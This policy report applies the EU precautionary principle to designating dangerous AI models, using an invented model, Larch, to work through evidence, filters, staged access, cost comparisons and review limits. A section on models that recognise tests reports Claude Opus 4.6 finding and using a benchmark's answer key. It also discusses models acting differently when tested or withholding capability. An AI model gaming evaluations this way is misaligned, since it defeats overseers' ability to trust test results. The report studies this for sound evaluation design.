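Companies can act quickly. Anthropic had its safeguards running on the day it released Opus 4, whereas the Commission needed about four months in 2013 to turn EFSA's conclusions on bees into restrictions. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks. It can do this because it sees the attacks, the wrongly blocked requests and the test results before anyone else.

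A voluntary rule can also make a company prepare safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author helped develop the idea of such policies with the evaluator METR in 2023, says that one original goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company may not train a more capable model until certain protections exist, its staff have a strong reason to build them in time. The history of Opus 4 supports this, because Anthropic began work on the ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether any model would need them.

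Amodei also hopes that good practices will spread because engineers and customers favour companies that adopt them. OpenAI's designation came two months after Anthropic's, which fits this theory. But OpenAI had its own framework and tests, so it might have made the designation anyway.

### The case against

A company that designates its own model is judging a product it sells, under rules it can change. Anthropic's policy moved from version 2.2 in May 2025 to version 3.4 in July 2026, and the August risk report lists a changed threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, and governments also revise their views on risk, but a company that loosens its own policy does not have to defend the change in court or to voters.

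Caution can also be good publicity. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared, and that its shares rose on the news. This is welcome if it makes safety profitable. However, investors can see an announcement much more easily than they can judge whether a classifier works, so they may reward promises of safety more than effective safeguards.

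Independent evaluators could reduce this problem. Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have. When Amodei first proposed the idea in September, he wanted such evaluators to be free to publish their findings, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Publication would let outsiders check a designation without waiting for the company's own account, but it would not let anyone order the company to keep its safeguards.

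Lifland would give governments the power to block models, despite the disputes this would cause, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Amodei also wants governments to have that power, and he wants a law to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals, so its voluntary measures are likely to be weaker than the rules it would accept if they applied to every company.

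## A designation procedure built from the conditions

Neither the AI Act nor the companies' own frameworks apply all of the Communication's conditions to a model whose danger nobody has established. A designator that wanted to apply them could follow six steps:

1. Record the evidence and its gaps.
2. State the level of protection.
3. Choose the least restrictive safeguards that achieve it.
4. Compare action with inaction.
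5. Assign the missing research.
6. Set review triggers and exit conditions.

This procedure is this report's own, and no law or official guidance sets it out for AI models. Every step would be voluntary for a company. If the Commission restricted a model on precautionary grounds, the courts would expect it to examine the evidence carefully, choose a proportionate measure and, since the fipronil judgment, compare the consequences of acting and not acting. The other steps draw on the Communication and on trade law, neither of which would bind the Commission here.

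An invented general-purpose model, Larch, can show how the steps work. People will use Larch through its developer's website, and tests cannot rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. In this example, the designator has the power to impose any safeguards it chooses.

### Evidence and the level of protection

Larch's developer can copy a real experiment, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Four of the people with AI completed the core tasks, and so did five of those without it.

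The AI group still got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose Larch's developer repeats the trial with 150 novices. Eight of the 75 who use Larch finish, compared with five of the 75 who do not. That is 1.6 times as many, but because so few novices finish, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of ratios that fit the data) runs from about 0.5 to 4.7. The result is therefore consistent with Larch giving no help and with it more than quadrupling a novice's chance of finishing.

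The European Commission wanted a scientific report to include the scientists' views on how reliable their assessment is, what remains uncertain and what needs more research. The report should also describe the assumptions that fill gaps in the data. Decision-makers should take account of a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible.

Larch's report would have to address contrary evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet. Both results could be right, because the tasks were so different. The report should explain which kind of task is closer to the step where would-be attackers get stuck.

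The designator then needs a level of protection precise enough for a test to show whether the model meets it. For Larch, the rule might be that the model may at most double a novice's chance of finishing the trial tasks, and that this counts as shown only if the upper end of the confidence interval for that ratio is below two. Politicians should choose the figure, but a company that sets its own should at least publish it.

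Larch misses this standard, because 4.7 is above two. The models in the real trial would also miss it, at 2.62, even though slightly fewer people succeeded with them than without them. A small trial produces a wide interval, so a low-evidence designation may restrict a harmless model simply because the testers recruited too few people. That is a good reason to keep the safeguards mild at this stage and collect more data.

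A fixed number also limits how cautious the testers can be. *What Price Safety?* (Majone, 2002), an early critique of the Communication, argues that a regulator who always prefers the most conservative method has no obvious place to stop short of zero exposure. Toxicologists can test the most sensitive species, then its most sensitive strain, then the most sensitive animal. AI testers face the same temptation. If they double their estimate for more skilled users, double it again for more persistent ones and again for better prompts, they have multiplied it by eight.

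A limit on the ratio is not ideal, because doubling a one-in-a-million chance matters much less than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance. A limit on the expected number of attacks would be better, but nobody knows how many people would attempt one.

### Matching safeguards to the evidence

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, suggests matching the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. For an AI model suspected of helping with biological weapons, the grades could look like this:

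| Evidence | Measures | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible route to harm, but no relevant test results | Reporting and further testing | Users notice no difference while the developer runs tests |
| Test results that cannot show the model is within the level of protection | Targeted filters and staged access | The public gets a filtered version, and vetted researchers get fuller access |
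| A measured increase in what novices can do that exceeds the level of protection, even with filters and staged access | Withholding release | The developer keeps the model back until better safeguards pass a test |

Strong evidence that a model is dangerous does not justify withholding it if a filter would deal with the danger. The level of protection determines how effective the filter must be.

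Larch is in the middle row. In the worst plausible case from its trial, it multiplies a novice's chance of success by 4.7. Suppose the filter stops a fraction *f* of novices, and those it stops are no better off than they would be with only the internet. The average novice's chance is then 1 + (1 − *f*) × 3.7 times what it would be without Larch. This equals two when *f* is about 0.73, so a filter that stops three-quarters of novices would be enough, and withholding Larch would be disproportionate. The developer should measure that fraction with people who try hard to get round the filter, because a real attacker will be more determined than the average volunteer.

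Staged access makes the filter less of a burden. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that company frameworks and compute thresholds set what developers must do as models improve, but barely address who may obtain a dangerous capability. It proposes using the same thresholds and evaluations to assign people to access tiers. A vaccine laboratory could then get Larch's full answers after a check of who works there, while an anonymous account could not. The check would have to be quick and open to small or little-known laboratories, or it would mostly benefit famous ones.

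### Comparing action with inaction

Suppose the filter, the vetting and the harmless requests Larch wrongly refuses together cost €200,000 a month, or €2.4 million a year. If an attack would do €10 billion of damage, these safeguards are worth their cost if they reduce the yearly chance of an attack by at least 1 in 4,200. Experts can debate that figure, though nobody can confirm that the safeguards achieve it. Their estimate should allow for people switching to other models.

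The Communication calls for comparing the "most likely" consequences of action and inaction. Majone objects that a consistent decision-maker has to consider all the consequences, weighted by their probability. The most likely consequence of releasing Larch without safeguards is that nobody builds a weapon, so a designator who compared only the most likely outcomes would never act against an unlikely catastrophe. The designator should therefore use Majone's method, even though he meant it as a criticism of precaution.

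### Research, reviews and an exit

To remove the designation, someone has to find out whether Larch really helps. If it makes no difference and about 7% of participants succeed, as in the first trial, a new trial would need around 900 people to have an 80% chance of showing that Larch does not double a novice's chance of success, with the top of the interval below two. That is six times as many people as the developer recruited.

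Measuring smaller steps provides more information per volunteer than measuring only whether people finish the whole sequence, because far more people complete an early step. Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got through 22 such steps, and people with AI did better on 21 of them. However, these results are less direct evidence about the harm that matters, because many people who complete the early steps never finish.

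The developer should pay for the research, because it will benefit if the safeguards end, but an independent laboratory should run it and publish the results whatever they are. The designator should name the laboratory and set a deadline for the results. Whoever causes a delay should bear some of the consequences. If the developer causes it, the safeguards should stay. If the developer delivers on time and the designator is late, the developer should be able to drop the most burdensome safeguard, perhaps by relaxing the vetting, while the filter stays on.

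For Larch, the designator could schedule a review every six months and hold an extra one if any of these things happened:

- A trial produced new results.
- Someone found a reliable way round the filter.
- An incident or near miss involved Larch or a similar model.
- Another developer released an equally capable model without safeguards.

The designation would end if the top of the confidence interval, measured without the filter, fell below two, or if politicians decided to accept a higher risk. If a trial showed that Larch was dangerous, the safeguards would stay or become stricter, and the designator could stop calling them provisional.

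### Why reviews affect proportionality

A measure's total burden depends on how long it lasts. Suppose Larch is in fact harmless, so its safeguards are unwarranted. The designator reviews them every *T* months, and each review has a probability *q* of ending them. If *q* is the same at every review, the safeguards last 1/*q* reviews, or *T*/*q* months, on average.

With a review every six months, the safeguards last 12 months on average if *q* = 0.5 and 60 months if *q* = 0.1. At €200,000 a month, the expected cost rises from €2.4 million to €12 million, even though the evidence and the safeguards were the same on the day of designation.

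Assigning the research raises *q*, because a reviewer with no new data will usually reach the same conclusion as last time. A large trial that raised *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 would save €9.6 million on average when the model is harmless, so it could be worth running even if it cost several million euros.

More frequent reviews are a less reliable remedy. Reviewing every three months halves the average duration of the safeguards if *q* stays at 0.1. But if only half as much new evidence is available at each review, *q* may fall to about 0.05, and the average returns to 60 months. A lenient reviewer could also raise *q*, but would end some measures that people still need. Good research helps the reviewer identify those measures.

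In *Afton Chemical* and *Gowan*, the Court of Justice viewed the restrictions more favourably because the authorities could revise or renew the rules later. That possibility deserves much less weight if nobody is collecting the evidence a revision would need. A designator that calls its measure temporary should be able to explain why a review could realistically end it.

### Where AI differs from food and chemicals

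So far, Larch could almost be a pesticide. The comparison breaks down in several places, and some of them require a different procedure.

#### Released weights

A food company can recall a contaminated product and protect the customers who have not yet eaten it. But if Larch's developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them and run Larch without the filter, and no later decision will affect those copies. A review could then relax the safeguards but not effectively tighten them.

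The designator would therefore have to finish the comparison before the developer published the weights, and the middle row of the table would have to be stricter. Larch could be available through a filtered website while its weights stayed private. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Group on Ethics and the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors, supports this distinction. It recommends allowing lower-risk uses of AI to move faster, but requiring stronger testing and effective safeguards for deployments that are difficult to reverse.

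Waiting will always look safer than publishing, so a decision to withhold the weights needs a condition for ending it. The developer might publish Larch's weights once a trial without the filter met the level of protection, or once someone else had published an equally capable model. After that, keeping Larch's weights private would achieve little and would still disadvantage the researchers and small companies that rely on open models, although this second condition does let the least careful developer determine the timing.

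#### Replacement before the review ends

The paper by Hong and colleagues is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after their trial ended on 22 August 2025. A trial of 900 people might take longer, and Larch's developer could have replaced the model by then. The AI Act does not solve this problem, because a provider has to wait six months before it can request a reassessment.

A designation should therefore cover a family of models and apply to each successor unless the developer shows that the new model is no more capable. If tests show that Larch gives novices little help, a weaker model from the same family probably does too, but a stronger one may give more. To avoid setting up every trial from the beginning, testers could run one trial continuously, keep recruiting novices who use only the internet, and add a new group for each new model.

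Even this may fail if the developer always releases a stronger model before the trial of the last one ends. No review will then reach a conclusion about the model people are using, and *q* will be close to zero however good the research is. Anthropic's ASL-3 designation of Claude Opus 4 went much this way. In such cases, the designator would have to rely on faster and less realistic tests, or require the developer to wait for results before releasing a successor. A required wait is a much heavier burden than a filter and needs stronger evidence.

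#### Scarce test guidelines

Pesticide makers can often follow test guidelines that governments have agreed on. AI testers have few such guidelines, and Mougan and colleagues treat methods for proportionate evaluation as something scientists still have to develop.

Until agreed guidelines exist, the designator and the developer should settle on the test and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, so that neither side can pick the most convenient test afterwards. Hong and colleagues similarly registered their main outcome in advance, and their statistical plan before they knew which group was which. A test agreed in advance may still be a poor one, so the designator should expect to revise the pass mark as researchers learn more, and should apply the new mark to every comparable model.

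#### Evidence in the developer's hands

Scientists outside a chemical company can buy its product and test it. Outsiders can also test a released AI model, but usually only with its filters on, and before release they depend on the developer for access.

The procedure therefore needs a rule for developers that refuse access. The designator could use the worst plausible value from the existing data until independent testers have properly examined the model. That would give Larch's developer a reason to cooperate, because testing would probably lower the value of 4.7. A refusal would justify requiring tests, but the rule must not let the designator treat it as evidence that a model can help make a weapon.

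Political support for outside testing is growing. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Ethics Advice Mechanism statement calls on Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers. The statement is right to treat this as a question of capacity, because a legal power to inspect a model is of little use to an authority that lacks the staff and computers to test it.

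#### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a rat in a toxicology study, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from the style of the questions that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research test, then found the answer key and used it. In other work by Anthropic, researchers found internal signs that a model had recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

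Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in conditions resembling ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model exceeds the limit even though it appeared to pass.

More tests of the same kind would not reveal that a model behaves differently in ordinary use, and neither would a single average over tests and ordinary use. If both are weighted equally, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in ordinary use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. Testers therefore have to measure the two separately.

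It is unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, one Chinese model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. But the suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test, but then carried out the instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) briefly reviews experiments that changed models' awareness of being tested, with effects that differed in size and direction between models. It also cites evidence that knowing about evaluations can make a model behave more safely even if it never mentions a test.

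For Larch, this makes evidence of danger more reliable than evidence of safety. If novices succeed in a test because of Larch's help, that shows Larch can help novices, but if they fail, Larch may have withheld help it could have given. The exit condition therefore has to include a check for withheld help, such as giving Larch the same problems once in an obvious test and once in a form that looks like ordinary use. The trial with novices is useful here because eight weeks of confused questions from real people probably look less like a test than a quiz does.

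Some tasks exist only as tests, so nobody can build a realistic comparison for them. In those cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the safety claim undetermined. Keeping a low-burden filter in place is then reasonable, but withholding a model is much harder to defend, because the developer could never produce the evidence needed to release it.

### Whether provisional measures become permanent

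Majone thought the Commission had made "provisional" almost meaningless by tying it to scientific certainty, which regulatory science rarely reaches. He also doubted that any trade panel could judge whether society still finds a risk too high, because that standard is so subjective.

This is a good objection to the Communication, and a numerical exit condition answers part of it, because anyone can check whether the top of an interval is below two. But a designator could still set a condition that no feasible study can meet, or keep finding reasons to order another trial.

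The procedure should therefore limit the number of inconclusive reviews. After four, which would take two years on Larch's timetable, the designator would have to end the safeguards or readopt them as an ordinary long-term policy, with a new comparison of costs and no promise that more research will settle the matter. If *q* is 0.5, about one in 16 unwarranted measures would last through four reviews. If *q* is 0.1, about two in three would, which would be a sign that the reviews do not work.

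This limit is better than automatic expiry, which would reward a developer for delaying the research. The designator could still readopt the measure every time, but it could no longer cite missing data as the reason.

### The risks of precaution

The other objection is that precaution creates risks of its own. Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle, which demands regulation whenever harm is possible, is paralysing because it forbids every option. It would forbid releasing Larch, because someone might use it to build a weapon, and also forbid withholding it, because that might delay a vaccine. He argues that people miss this because they fear a danger that comes easily to mind, or neglect how unlikely it is, and overlook the effects of a restriction elsewhere.

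Sunstein does not aim this argument at weaker versions of the principle, which hold only that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate, and he considers the Communication "generally quite sensible". His main complaint is that health should not always take precedence over money, because a tiny gain in health cannot justify an enormous cost, and because large costs can themselves damage people's health. For Larch, the priority of health settles very little anyway, since a blocked vaccine researcher and a biological attack both affect health.

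The six steps resemble the weak version of the precautionary principle, but they could become more like the strong one. A wide confidence interval is enough to put Larch under safeguards, and its developer then has to help pay for the work needed to lift them. The comparison of action with inaction keeps the procedure from becoming the strong version, but it must include the illnesses that researchers might have treated sooner without the safeguards. A designator that counted only the money spent on filters would make the mistake Sunstein describes.

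Majone gives an example of an authority taking too narrow a view of costs. In the late 1990s the Commission proposed strict limits on aflatoxins, which are carcinogens found in peanuts and other crops. World Bank economists estimated that, compared with the international standard, the limits would reduce nine African countries' exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64%, at a cost of about $700 million a year. The stricter limit would prevent less than one death a year in the EU, where about 33,000 people died of liver cancer annually. The Communication asks only for the overall cost to the EU, so an official could follow it and still ignore the African farmers. Larch's designator should count the burden on users everywhere, including laboratories in poorer countries that may find it hardest to pass a vetting process.

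Majone's deeper criticism is of decisions based only on the worst case. Suppose one option causes ten deaths if a danger is real and none if it is not, while another causes one death either way. Comparing only worst cases always favours the second option. Minimising expected deaths favours it only if the chance that the danger is real is above 10%. If the first option would cause 1.1 deaths instead of ten, comparing worst cases still favours the second, although the first has fewer expected deaths unless the danger is more than about 91% likely to be real.

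The calculation for Larch's filter is open to this criticism because it used the worst plausible value from the trial. That choice is defensible because the filter imposes little burden and the trial produced no reliable estimate. For more burdensome measures, the designator should use the whole range of possible values and give the extreme ones less weight.

Majone accepts precaution as legitimate where damage may be serious and irreversible, because the possible loss may then have no upper limit and nobody can calculate an expected value. A pandemic that began with an AI model's help could well qualify. But a designator should be careful with this exception, because if the loss is infinite, even the smallest chance of it outweighs every burden of designation, and no model could ever leave the category.

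A very large but finite figure would be better. If an attack would cost €1 trillion, Larch's filter and vetting would be worthwhile if they reduced the yearly chance of an attack by at least about 1 in 420,000. Withholding Larch, which might cost €50 million a month, would be worthwhile only if it reduced that chance by at least about 1 in 1,700. Even with a catastrophe of that size, the designator would have a reason to prefer the filter.
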